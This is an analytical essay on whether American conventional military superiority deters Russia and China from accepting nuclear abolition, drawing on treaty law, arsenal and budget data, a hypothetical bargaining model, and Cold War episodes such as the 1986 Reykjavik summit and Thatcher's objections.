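# Conventional military superiority as a barrier to Russian and Chinese acceptance of nuclear zero

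## What is nuclear zero, and why do non-nuclear forces matter to it?

Nuclear zero is the verified elimination of all nuclear weapons. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. Zero would mean dismantling all of these warheads and satisfying inspectors that no state had secretly kept any.

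Much of the debate over nuclear zero concerns cheating and whether great powers would go to war more readily without nuclear weapons. Another difficulty is that abolition would leave tanks, warships, aircraft and non-nuclear missiles in place, and the United States has the strongest non-nuclear forces. Russian leaders and many analysts think this gives America's rivals a reason to reject abolition.

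### The terms

Conventional forces are armed forces and weapons that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. A nuclear-powered vessel counts as conventional if it carries only conventional weapons. The US Navy's Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines both run on nuclear reactors, but the Virginia class carries conventional weapons, while the Columbia class, still under construction, will carry nuclear missiles. Of the two, only the Columbia class would lose its purpose at nuclear zero. In 2025 the United States allocated $13.9 billion to the Virginia programme and $9.9 billion to the Columbia programme, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), a standard public source for estimates of arsenals and military budgets.

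Precision strike is long-range attack with non-nuclear weapons accurate enough to hit a chosen building, launcher or vehicle. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers and Tomahawk cruise missiles struck Iran's nuclear sites. Eliason and Lynch, in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm*, judge that the strikes severely damaged the Iranian programme. The B-2 also carries nuclear bombs. Under nuclear zero it would no longer carry those, but it could still carry the kind of conventional bombs it dropped on Iran.

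Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons, launchers or command posts counterforce. Cold War planners expected to use mainly nuclear warheads for such attacks, but conventional weapons can also carry them out. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of the bombers that carry Russia's nuclear cruise missiles, and Kristensen and Korda count about 60 of these aircraft left from a fleet of around 67. Ukraine had a conventional reason to hit the bombers, since they also fire non-nuclear missiles at its cities, but Russia still lost nuclear launchers.

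A nuclear arsenal is survivable if enough of it would outlast a first strike to retaliate. States achieve this by hardening, which means putting weapons deep underground behind reinforced structures, or by concealment (Erästö 2021, *New Technologies and Nuclear Disarmament*). American missile submarines are the standard example of concealment. The fleet has 14, about 12 of them in service at any time, with some 970 warheads aboard, and an attacker would have to find every boat at sea. Nuclear deterrence between great powers has relied on the threat to retaliate because even a few warheads getting through would be a catastrophe, and a leakproof defence has always cost too much. Eliason and Lynch point out that this arrangement holds only if each side accepts the other's ability to destroy it.

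Missile defence, the sensors and interceptors used to destroy missiles or warheads in flight, unsettles that bargain. The current example is Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned national shield, for which SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. A shield that could not stop a full Russian salvo might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Erästö therefore treats missile defence and precision strike as a single problem, because precision strikes could shrink the retaliating force and missile defence could intercept what was left of it.

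The last term, low numbers, refers to arsenals of tens to a few hundred warheads that still deter, such as Britain's stockpile of about 225. Advocates of deep cuts argue that Russia and the United States could each reduce to a few hundred warheads and still deter attack. Erästö agrees, and traces the two countries' much larger stockpiles to Cold War doctrines for winning a nuclear war as well as preventing one.

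Conventional forces matter differently at low numbers, a stage short of zero, than at zero itself. At low numbers, the worry is disarmament by force. Suppose, purely for illustration and not as an estimate of any military's ability, that a first strike destroys nine warheads in ten. An arsenal of 1,550 would have 155 left to retaliate with, while an arsenal of Britain's size would have about 22. A defence that 155 warheads would overwhelm might cope with 22. At zero, there is no arsenal left to attack. States would fight or threaten each other with conventional forces, and the weaker side would have no nuclear weapons to fall back on.

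### What Article VI requires

The legal commitment to disarm comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Every party to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* undertakes in Article VI "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament, according to the official text from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The same sentence also commits them to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". General and complete disarmament means reducing all armed forces to what internal order requires, so states would give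 up carrier groups and armoured divisions as well as nuclear warheads.

The article sets no date, and on its face it only obliges states to negotiate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must also bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion. Its advisory opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, carries authority but is not binding. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are more or less outside it.

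Article VI also does not specify a sequence. Nuclear disarmament and general disarmament can be read as separate duties, each to be met when possible, or as a package to be carried out together. The preamble is closer to the second reading, because it refers to the elimination of nuclear weapons from national arsenals "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". Preambles help lawyers interpret a treaty but do not usually create duties, so this wording does little to settle the question. Still, a government that wants nuclear disarmament to wait for conventional disarmament can quote it.

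### From Prague to Shenzhen

The goal of nuclear zero returned to official agendas between 2007 and 2009. In January 2007 George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, all senior figures of the American Cold War establishment, called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. President Barack Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in April 2009, adding that it might not be reached in his lifetime. That September the UN Security Council endorsed creating the conditions for it.

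In practice, a treaty of moderate cuts followed. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague in April 2010 (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026).

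New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated a successor. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and no negotiations are under way. American and Russian long-range nuclear forces last had no treaty cap in 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members ended their review conference without an agreed final document, for the third time in a row.

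Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts were hard for him to make.

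Nuclear zero remains a formal goal. In 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers declared their desire for progress towards "a world without nuclear weapons with undiminished security for all". Undiminished security is the principle that no disarmament step should leave any party less secure. It makes conventional forces relevant to disarmament diplomacy, because a state that expects to be weaker without its warheads can object that a step violates a principle all five have accepted.

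### Warheads and budgets

The usual way to start estimating how much weaker each state would be is to compare its warheads with its military budget. The table below uses Kristensen and Korda's warhead estimates for January 2026 and SIPRI's spending figures for 2025. The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, but the stockpile column does not.

| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total warheads | Military spending | Share of GDP |
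|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | $954 billion | 3.1% |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | $190 billion (est.) | 7.5% (est.) |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | $336 billion (est.) | 1.7% (est.) |

Russia has at least as many warheads as the United States but spends only a fifth as much on its military. China trails in both, as the United States has about six times as many warheads and spends 2.8 times as much. Zero would remove the larger gap in numbers, but a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may deter nearly as well as several thousand. The spending gap has also narrowed, from 3.2 to 1 in 2024. Over the decade to 2025, Chinese spending rose by 62 per cent in real terms, compared with 11 per cent for the United States.

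Military budgets are a poor measure of usable power, partly because of what they include. The totals cover nuclear forces, which nuclear zero would abolish, and military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025 mainly because the United States approved no new supplemental money for Ukraine, so the fall does not represent a matching loss of American ships or aircraft. Russia's total includes the running cost of a war, and the government classifies about 79 per cent of its national defence budget.

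SIPRI also converts roubles and yuan into dollars at market exchange rates, although soldiers' pay, shells and locally built ships cost less in Russia and China than in the United States. If a dollar's worth of yuan bought twice as much military capability in China as a dollar buys in the United States, the American lead of 2.8 to 1 would shrink to 1.4 to 1. The true multiplier is disputed and varies by item. It is large for infantry and small or absent for advanced electronics. Sanctions can have the opposite effect, because Russia now pays more for some foreign components that it buys through indirect routes.

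Distance from the fight may matter more than either. Taiwan lies roughly 160 kilometres from the Chinese mainland and more than 10,000 from California. China could use aircraft, missiles and ships from home bases, while the United States would have to supply its forces across the Pacific and rely on a handful of bases within Chinese missile range. The United States spends a good part of its military budget on tanker aircraft, transport ships and overseas bases to overcome distance, and its forces have commitments on several continents. Russia has land borders with several NATO members and could likewise concentrate its forces near home. A country can therefore lead the world in military power and still be evenly matched, or at a disadvantage, near another country's coast.

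Geography also gives the United States protection that Russia and China lack. No hostile army is near its borders, and its bombers, submarines and cruise missiles can strike deep inside either country. Neither rival has a comparable network of bases near American shores. Russian and Chinese planners considering a world without nuclear weapons would worry more about that reach than about total military spending.

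Including allies shifts the comparison back in America's favour. SIPRI puts the 32 NATO members' combined military spending at $1,581 billion in 2025, or 55 per cent of the world's total. The European members alone spent $559 billion, nearly three times Russia's figure. Japan, South Korea and Australia, all American treaty allies, add another $145 billion. This spending does not produce a single army, because each government decides for itself whether to fight and allies duplicate one another's equipment. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, calls the fraying of America's relations with its allies one of the two developments that most affect global security today.

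The war in Ukraine suggests that military spending does not reliably predict results. Russia borders Ukraine and outspent it by more than two to one in 2025, yet it is still fighting a war of attrition in the fifth year. Foreign aid to Ukraine, which is counted in the donors' budgets and not in Kyiv's, explains part of this. It is harder to say how either side would have fared in a world without nuclear weapons, and that cannot be determined from budgets.

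Nuclear zero would take the same weapon away from every state that has it. It would not leave those states equally strong.

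## How does the argument run, and which of its steps are weak?

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and came to think that American conventional strength stood in the way. In April 2009, less than two weeks after Obama's Prague speech, he told a disarmament conference in Rome that American military superiority would be an "insurmountable obstacle" to a nuclear-free world. He wanted governments to negotiate over military budgets and weapons in space as well. William Perry, who co-wrote the 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article, was there and disagreed. He accepted that other problems needed attention but saw no reason for nuclear talks to wait for them.

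Gorbachev repeated the point to Mohr and Schepp (2015) in *US Military an 'Insurmountable Obstacle to a Nuclear-Free World'*, an interview for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. He said that a country whose military budget was nearly as large as those of all other countries combined "would enjoy total military supremacy if nuclear weapons were abolished". He exaggerated, since SIPRI put the American share of world military spending at about 36 per cent in 2013, but the argument does not depend on the larger figure.

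Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Russia and China use nuclear weapons to offset American conventional power.
2. Nuclear zero would take that offset away.
3. The United States could use its remaining advantage to coerce them, or to intervene against them and their friends.
4. No promise or treaty would reliably close the gap.
5. Russia and China will therefore refuse zero.

Specialists who favour disarmament have made much the same case. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton (2009; first published 2008) expected Russia and China to want assurance, early in any process of cuts, that abolition would not increase America's relative power. In *A Sustainable Approach to Nuclear Zero*, Futter and Zala (2013) make the point more strongly, calling nuclear weapons the "great equalisers" among major powers and arguing that removing them would magnify the United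 States' existing lead.

### The American case for zero

Some Americans favour zero for the same reason that Gorbachev thought it out of reach. In *A Realist's Rationale for a World without Nuclear Weapons*, Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, points to American geography, conventional forces and alliances. When he was writing in the mid-2010s, the US Navy had about 3,600 Tomahawk cruise missiles and ten large aircraft carriers, while China and Russia had one carrier each. Pifer thinks zero would even strengthen American guarantees to allies, because a president could defend allies without risking a nuclear attack on an American city.

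Pifer concedes that Russia may see zero differently, since it borders both NATO and a rising China and lags behind the West in advanced conventional weapons. He treats this as a question of whether zero is feasible, separate from whether Americans should want it. The two questions are hard to separate, because the advantages that make zero attractive to him are the ones Russia would have to accept.

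The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy cited "the growth of unrivaled U.S. conventional military capabilities" as a reason the country could manage with fewer nuclear weapons. Futter and Zala think the administration relied on conventional weapons partly to placate critics at home, who worried that nuclear cuts would weaken the United States. But the same review gave Russian and Chinese officials reason to expect that the United States would be no weaker with fewer warheads.

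Opponents of abolition use the point too. Leah and Lowther (2017), in *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace*, agree that disarmament would disproportionately benefit the United States. They think it would make the world safer for American power projection but not more stable.

### Where the premises are open to challenge

Few specialists dispute that Russia relies on nuclear weapons to offset its conventional inferiority, a point Acton (2011) makes directly in *Low Numbers*. Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary whom Perkovich and Acton quote, thought that fear of American intervention made nuclear weapons more attractive to other states too. How well the offset works is less clear. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, argue that nuclear threats often lack credibility. Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend the four territories that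 Russia annexed, but Ukraine has kept trying to liberate them and has also seized land in Russia's Kursk region. If Russia's arsenal could not make Ukraine leave Kursk, it may be less effective against the United States than the argument implies.

But Acton and Panda also think nuclear threats are most credible when a state's existence is in danger, and that nuclear weapons add most to the political power of states that are otherwise weak. An American campaign to overthrow the government in Moscow would plainly endanger the state's existence, but a war over a border province might not. Cases such as Ukraine's bid to join NATO fall in between, and there Acton and Panda judge that Russia's arsenal probably contributed to American reluctance. The offset therefore seems real but narrow, and it works best against the kind of attack that Russian and Chinese leaders would fear most.

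A nuclear offset can also protect an aggressor. Leah and Lowther quote Saddam Hussein reasoning that if the Arabs had a bomb to cancel out Israel's, their conventional armies could fight. At nuclear zero, Russia would also lose some of the protection it has while attacking its neighbours. Other governments need not treat that as a loss of security that deserves compensation, but it still gives Moscow a reason to refuse.

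The second premise leaves out what the United States would give up. Acton and Panda count more than thirty allies that Washington tries to reassure with its nuclear weapons. American war plans also include the option of striking an enemy's nuclear forces first. Abolition would end both uses, so a Russian planner would have to weigh the loss of Russia's arsenal against the loss of America's. Futter and Zala expect the United States to come out ahead, because it is better placed than any other country to use conventional weapons for tasks now assigned to nuclear ones.

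Nuclear zero also would not completely remove a weaker state's ability to offset conventional inferiority. Perkovich and Acton expect disarmed states to keep the expertise, and probably some of the infrastructure, to rebuild a few weapons rather quickly. A weaker state could therefore threaten to rebuild. But the United States could rebuild too, and might bomb a rival's plants before they produced anything.

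The best reason to doubt the third premise, that the United States would exploit its advantage, is probably that most of the world already lives with American conventional superiority and has no nuclear weapons. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, do not expect an American attack. But Russia and China have serious disputes with Washington, and governments in that position have less cause to feel safe. The United States fired Tomahawks at Iraq in two wars, at Libya in 2011 and at Iran in 2025, none of which had nuclear weapons. But Russia and China are far stronger than those countries, and an American invasion of either would be close to impossible even without nuclear weapons.

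Coercion would not require an invasion, though. To show that deterrence would survive abolition, Pifer imagines ten B-2 bombers, each carrying fifteen precision-guided bombs, attacking 150 key buildings in an enemy capital. He means to reassure Americans, but a Russian general could read the passage as a description of what Moscow would face.

Such pressure is more likely to arise over disputed territory than through an attempt at conquest. Perkovich and Acton list Taiwan and, less certainly, Russia's borderlands among the conflicts that would have to be settled or stabilised before abolition. In their view, nuclear weapons help states prevent outsiders from imposing a settlement. Conventional threats would also be more credible than nuclear ones. Leah and Lowther note that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while states fired ballistic missiles with non-nuclear warheads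 in at least six conflicts between 1973 and 2003.

Governments could try to close the gap by treaty. NATO and Russia have negotiated limits on conventional forces before, and Perkovich and Acton think similar measures would probably be necessary around Russia and China. They add that the United States would have to show it was willing to give up intervening alone or with a small coalition.

American superiority is hard to limit by treaty because it depends on quality as much as on numbers. Satellites, sensors and fast data processing let American forces strike quickly and accurately, but arms control has traditionally worked by counting weapons. A treaty could cap bombers at a hundred without limiting how well each one finds its targets. Perkovich and Acton say the world has no experience of negotiating limits that complex. This part of the fourth premise is a judgement about what diplomats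 can manage, and new methods of verification could weaken it. Whether a limit would last is a harder question.

### Attack on the way to zero, and dominance afterwards

The argument often conflates two dangers that call for different evidence: a disarming attack on a small arsenal before zero, and conventional military dominance after it. Perkovich and Acton cite the American analyst Larry Wortzel, who reported that Chinese military thinkers fear a conventional attack on their missiles could leave China without a deterrent. Futter and Zala describe similar worries about Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for conventional weapons that could hit a target anywhere in the world in as little as an hour. Both accounts are good evidence that China would hesitate to keep a small arsenal within reach of such weapons, but weaker evidence that it would refuse zero, since it would then have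 no nuclear missiles to lose. Gorbachev's warning is about dominance after zero, which hiding missiles better would not prevent.

Missile defence shows most clearly why the distinction matters. It threatens small arsenals, but Perkovich and Acton note that at zero it could make disarmament safer by protecting everyone against a state that had hidden a few warheads. Futter and Zala therefore suggest delaying the deployment of defences until nuclear reductions have gone far enough, an idea Reagan raised with Gorbachev at the 1986 Reykjavik summit. Futter and Zala admit that this delay would not reduce American superiority once the weapons were gone.

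Perkovich and Acton think the conventional imbalance need not block cuts to low numbers. They argue that a state can offset conventional inferiority with either 300 warheads or 3,000, as long as it can still destroy its opponent's capital and leadership centres after suffering an attack. Conventional inferiority would then be no harder to bear than it has been in the past. They also expect successful cuts to improve the political climate for managing conventional forces. By Acton and Panda's count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have not pursued counterforce capabilities. This offers the argument some support, because it suggests that those states think a modest force able to retaliate is enough.

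Much depends on Perkovich and Acton's assumption that arsenals would be survivable and that governments had dealt with missile defence. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond U.S.-Russia Arms Control* (2010), they asked whether stability at low numbers depends more on the size of forces or on their survivability, and called on governments to commission studies. A year later Acton was more cautious about conventional forces. He proposed cutting the American and Russian stockpiles to 500 warheads each, about a tenth of their size at the time, with no more than about half that number for any other state. He wrote that governments would have to limit certain high-precision conventional weapons to get there, and called stabilising the conventional balance "daunting but necessary".

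Russia's position in 2013 was closer to Acton's later view. When Obama proposed further reductions that June, Moscow indicated that it would pursue them only if negotiations also covered missile defence and long-range precision strike, according to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. Russia then had thousands of warheads, far more than the low numbers at which an attack becomes a serious worry. It may have been looking ahead to later cuts, or bargaining. Either way, part of Moscow's stated reason for refusing reductions was an imbalance that, in theory, need not block them.

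### A worked example

Even if all four premises are true, refusal does not follow, because a state might accept a weaker position in return for removing the danger of nuclear war. The following example shows this trade-off with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose that everything in dispute between two states is worth 100. With nuclear weapons, the weaker state expects to get half of it in negotiations. After zero, its conventional inferiority cuts that share to 0.3. Its bargaining loss is:

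(0.5 − 0.3) × 100 = 20

Zero also removes a nuclear war risk of 0.5 per cent a year. Without zero, the chance of at least one war over 40 years would be 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the state's loss from a nuclear war would be 100, zero spares it an expected loss of about 18. The state accepts zero if this avoided loss is at least as large as its bargaining loss. Here the avoided loss of 18 is less than the bargaining loss of 20, so the state refuses. If its share fell only to 0.35, the bargaining loss would be 15 and it would accept.

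| Share after zero | Yearly nuclear war risk | Cost of nuclear war | Bargaining loss | Nuclear loss avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5% | 100 | 20 | 18 | Refuse |
| 0.35 | 0.5% | 100 | 15 | 18 | Accept |
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 100 | 15 | 4 | Refuse |
| 0.30 | 1% | 100 | 20 | 33 | Accept |
| 0.30 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 20 | 182 | Accept |

Small changes in the assumed values reverse the decision. With a share of 0.30, the state switches from refusal to acceptance once the yearly risk of nuclear war passes about 0.56 per cent, and nobody can measure that risk so precisely. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the conventional balance and still reach opposite conclusions.

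The result depends even more on the harm assigned to nuclear war. A value of 100 makes nuclear war only as bad as losing everything in dispute, which is far too low for a war that destroyed a country. At 1,000, the state would accept nuclear zero even if it expected to lose every dispute afterwards. Refusing would then make sense only if its leaders thought nuclear war extremely unlikely or put a very high value on what they might lose. Leaders who expect the United States to use its advantage to overthrow them might well value it that highly, because their own survival would be at stake.

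The example also leaves out conventional war. Leah and Lowther argue that abolition would make such wars more likely, because leaders would no longer fear escalation to nuclear use. Suppose zero added a 0.25 per cent yearly risk of a conventional war, with its harm valued at 40. Over 40 years this would reduce the benefit of zero by about 4, to 14, and the state that would have accepted a share of 0.35 would now refuse. Pifer expects the opposite, that any world able to agree on abolition would already have better relations between states. He accepts that reasonable people can weigh these risks differently.

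Governments also have motives that this arithmetic leaves out. Perkovich and Acton stress loss aversion, the tendency to value something more because one already has it. In 2006, Prime Minister Tony Blair defended replacing Britain's nuclear submarines partly by arguing that giving up a mainstay of national security was too great a risk in an uncertain world.

France and India do not fit the argument well. France is an American ally with no reason to fear American intervention, yet Perkovich and Acton found its officials openly hostile to abolition. India is much weaker than the United States in conventional forces, but Perkovich and Acton judged it the most willing of the nuclear-armed states to take part, though it would still want to be confident of its conventional balance with China and Pakistan. These judgements date from 2008, but they suggest that weakness relative to the United States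 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to refuse zero. Its conventional balance with a particular adversary may matter more.

### Why compensation might not work

If zero would leave a state worse off by 2, an obvious solution is to compensate it. Suppose nuclear war would also mean a loss of 100 for the United States. Zero would then be worth 38 to Washington, with 18 from the lower risk of nuclear war and 20 from bargaining gains. Washington could give its rival 10, through trade concessions, troop withdrawals or recognition of a border, and both countries would be better off than with nuclear weapons.

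The deal can still fail, because the United States would have to honour it after its rival had disarmed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One side cannot bind itself not to exploit its advantage later, so the other rejects a bargain that would have benefited both. Paying a billion dollars barely changes a state's military power, but giving up the nuclear weapons that offset its conventional weakness weakens it in every later negotiation, including any over whether it receives the compensation it was promised.

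An American president's sincere promise never to exploit the imbalance would not remove the difficulty, because the 40 years in the example cover ten presidential terms and later presidents might not keep it. Both the United States and Russia have abandoned security agreements that they came to see as against their interests. In 2001 the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

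Advance compensation would help only if the United States could not take it back. Cash and technology are difficult to recover, but they do not protect a capital from air attack. Troop withdrawals would do more for the rival's security, but the United States could send the troops back. The United States would also take a risk by compensating the rival first, because the rival could accept the compensation and keep its warheads.

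Agreement is still possible. Weaker states often sign treaties with stronger ones, and a country that breaks its promises will find it harder to make new agreements. A rival's ability to rebuild its arsenal would give the United States another reason to keep its word, provided the rival could protect its facilities while it rebuilt. But the commitment problem is most severe when a single step produces a large and lasting shift in power, and the step from a small survivable arsenal to none could do that.

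### Could conventional deterrents make zero easier?

Some disarmament advocates reject the idea that advanced conventional weapons are an obstacle to nuclear disarmament. In *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a Toda Peace Institute paper, Sauer (2024) argues that these weapons could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Fast, accurate missiles can seriously damage an opponent's forces, industry and command systems. Because they would kill far fewer civilians than nuclear weapons, a threat to use them is easier to believe. In Sauer's view, governments that could rely on such missiles would be more willing to give up their nuclear weapons.

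Sauer finds hints of this thinking in several countries. South Korea relies on conventional precision strike as its own main deterrent against North Korea, including the threat of killing the North's leadership. China has deployed a hypersonic missile, the DF-17, which it describes as purely conventional. In 2017 Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, spoke of a possible gradual shift from nuclear to non-nuclear deterrence. But none of these states has given up nuclear protection. South Korea still has an American nuclear guarantee, and Russia and China have kept their arsenals. Sauer does not expect nuclear-armed states to make the switch soon.

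His argument exposes a gap in the second premise. Zero would remove only the nuclear part of a rival's offset. If Russia or China could inflict unacceptable damage with conventional weapons, it would not need to match the United States ship for ship. Deterrence would depend on how the harm it could do compared with what Washington stood to gain from coercing it. In the worked example, a stronger conventional deterrent might raise the state's share after zero from 0.30 to 0.35 and change its decision on zero.

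If conventional threats are more believable because leaders might actually carry them out, the risk is that American conventional threats become more believable too. Perkovich and Acton anticipated another risk, that Russia and China might strengthen their conventional forces to fill the gap left by nuclear weapons and that alarmed neighbours might respond in kind. To address these risks, Sauer proposes limiting conventional weapons by treaty. He lists such limits among the conditions for abolition, along with intrusive verification and the participation of every nuclear-armed state.

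Sauer also argues that some of the same technologies are making nuclear forces more vulnerable, and expects this to weaken the case for keeping them. A government that trusted its own conventional missiles might agree, but one that thought American missiles were better could respond to the vulnerability by building more warheads.

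## Have states with weaker armies refused nuclear disarmament before?

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies believed they had the weaker army in Europe and relied on nuclear weapons to compensate. When the Soviet Union proposed abolition in 1986, Western officials objected for much the same reason Gorbachev would give from the other side in 2009. The conventional balance reversed after 1991, so it is possible to check whether attitudes to abolition did too.

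### Eisenhower's New Look

In October 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a secret strategy, later known as the New Look, that made nuclear weapons the centre of American defence. The National Security Council (1953) judged that NATO's forces could inflict heavy losses on a Soviet attacking force but could not stop a full-scale attack from overrunning Western Europe. It expected the allies to lose a good deal of territory at the start, even with the West German divisions then planned. The council believed the main deterrent was America's evident determination to retaliate with atomic weapons.

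Money also mattered. The federal government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion in the 1953 fiscal year, and the council feared that heavier taxes or inflation would damage the economy that paid for defence. It wanted to deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost". It estimated that the Soviet Union was spending about a sixth of its national output on the military. The United States and Western Europe were much richer, and could probably have matched the Soviet army if they had spent a similar share. NATO's conventional weakness was therefore partly a choice. A state that relies on nuclear weapons to save money could give them up and pay for a larger army, an option not open to a state that cannot afford one.

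Under the strategy, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions" in a war. The State and Defense departments soon disagreed about what this meant, as Smith told Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953). The council had also foreseen that an American threat to start a nuclear war over a local attack would become harder to believe as the Soviet arsenal grew.

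### Why NATO would not promise no first use

NATO answered that problem in the 1960s with flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces where possible and using nuclear weapons first if those forces failed. A no-first-use pledge, a promise to use nuclear weapons only after an opponent has, would have ruled out this strategy. Such a pledge restricts a state much less than abolition does, so a government that rejects the pledge because its army is too weak would presumably reject abolition too.

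In *Nuclear weapons and the Atlantic Alliance* (1982), four former American officials, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, urged NATO to move towards a no-first-use pledge. They accepted that NATO would first have to rebuild confidence in its conventional forces. They also expected West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons of its own, to be most affected by the change. Bundy and McNamara sent President Ronald Reagan a summary, reminding him that he had said everybody would lose a nuclear war.

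NATO's leaders met in Bonn that June and made a different promise, which a British minister later read to Parliament: "None of our weapons will ever be used except in response to attack" (Hansard, 1983). This left them free to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The same month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pledged that his country would never use nuclear weapons first, which was a smaller concession for the Soviet Union because it had the larger army.

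NATO's commander in Europe, the American general Bernard Rogers, told the US Senate in March 1987 that NATO would "face fairly quickly the decision to escalate to a nuclear response" if the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact attacked with conventional forces (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*). The former West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt, however, thought it unrealistic to expect West German soldiers to go on fighting after the first few nuclear explosions on their own soil (quoted in Guertner, *Conventional Deterrence After Arms Control*, 1989).

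### Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few colleagues on the Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan. Many American officials dismissed it as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016).

The two leaders met in Reykjavik, Iceland, that October. Reagan proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles within ten years, and Gorbachev countered by proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Accounts of Reagan's reply differ. In ADST's *From START to Finish* (2022), an American participant recalls that Reagan asked to keep air- and sea-launched cruise missiles as an "insurance policy" until the two sides had corrected the conventional imbalance. But Time's *No Nukes* reported that the Soviets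 said Reagan had agreed to a sweeping proposal, and that administration officials conceded this was not a serious misrepresentation.

Four days after the summit, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, asked Reagan to back away from abolishing all nuclear weapons. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* distinguished this from abolishing only ballistic missiles, which would let each side keep up to half of its existing strategic force on bombers and cruise missiles. Soviet commanders would then hesitate to mass tanks for a breakthrough, he argued, because the tanks would make a good nuclear target. Without any nuclear weapons, peace would depend on how a potential aggressor judged the opposing armies, as it had on the eve of the Second World War. Poindexter doubted that NATO could build strong enough armies within ten years. Until it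 did, he expected Moscow to find it easier to coerce Western Europe, even without invading.

Gorbachev later made the same argument with the countries reversed. Poindexter's note is also good evidence that the reasoning can be sincere, because it was top secret and written for one reader, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating to influence Moscow. He recorded that Reagan read it and agreed.

The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had already telephoned Reagan with the same objection. By Poindexter's account, she feared that the Soviets "could just sweep across Europe". In November she went to Camp David, the presidential retreat, to press the point. Powell's *Camp David* (1986), a speaking note prepared for her, cited Soviet advantages of 2 to 1 in tanks, 3 to 1 in artillery and 2 to 1 in tactical aircraft. According to the note, the Europeans had no practicable way to close the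 gap and would seek an accommodation with Moscow instead. Thatcher therefore opposed even the abolition of ballistic missiles, which Poindexter supported.

Thatcher had other objections that an even balance of conventional forces in Europe would not have resolved. Britain was buying Trident missiles from the United States, and in her note she asked Reagan to confirm the sale. The Labour opposition wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and an American president who agreed would have helped its case. She also doubted that inspectors could verify abolition. Poindexter reported that she made a further argument, taken from Winston Churchill, that only an independent nuclear deterrent let a smaller country equal the power of a bigger one.

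Thatcher told the Commons in *Prime Minister (Visit to Washington)* that she and Reagan had given priority at Camp David to halving strategic weapons and limiting medium-range missiles. They also agreed that NATO would still need nuclear deterrence "based on a mix of systems", in the words of her foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe (Hansard, 1986). Other West European governments were more guarded. Yost found that they publicly praised the Reykjavik proposals while worrying about American competence and reliability.

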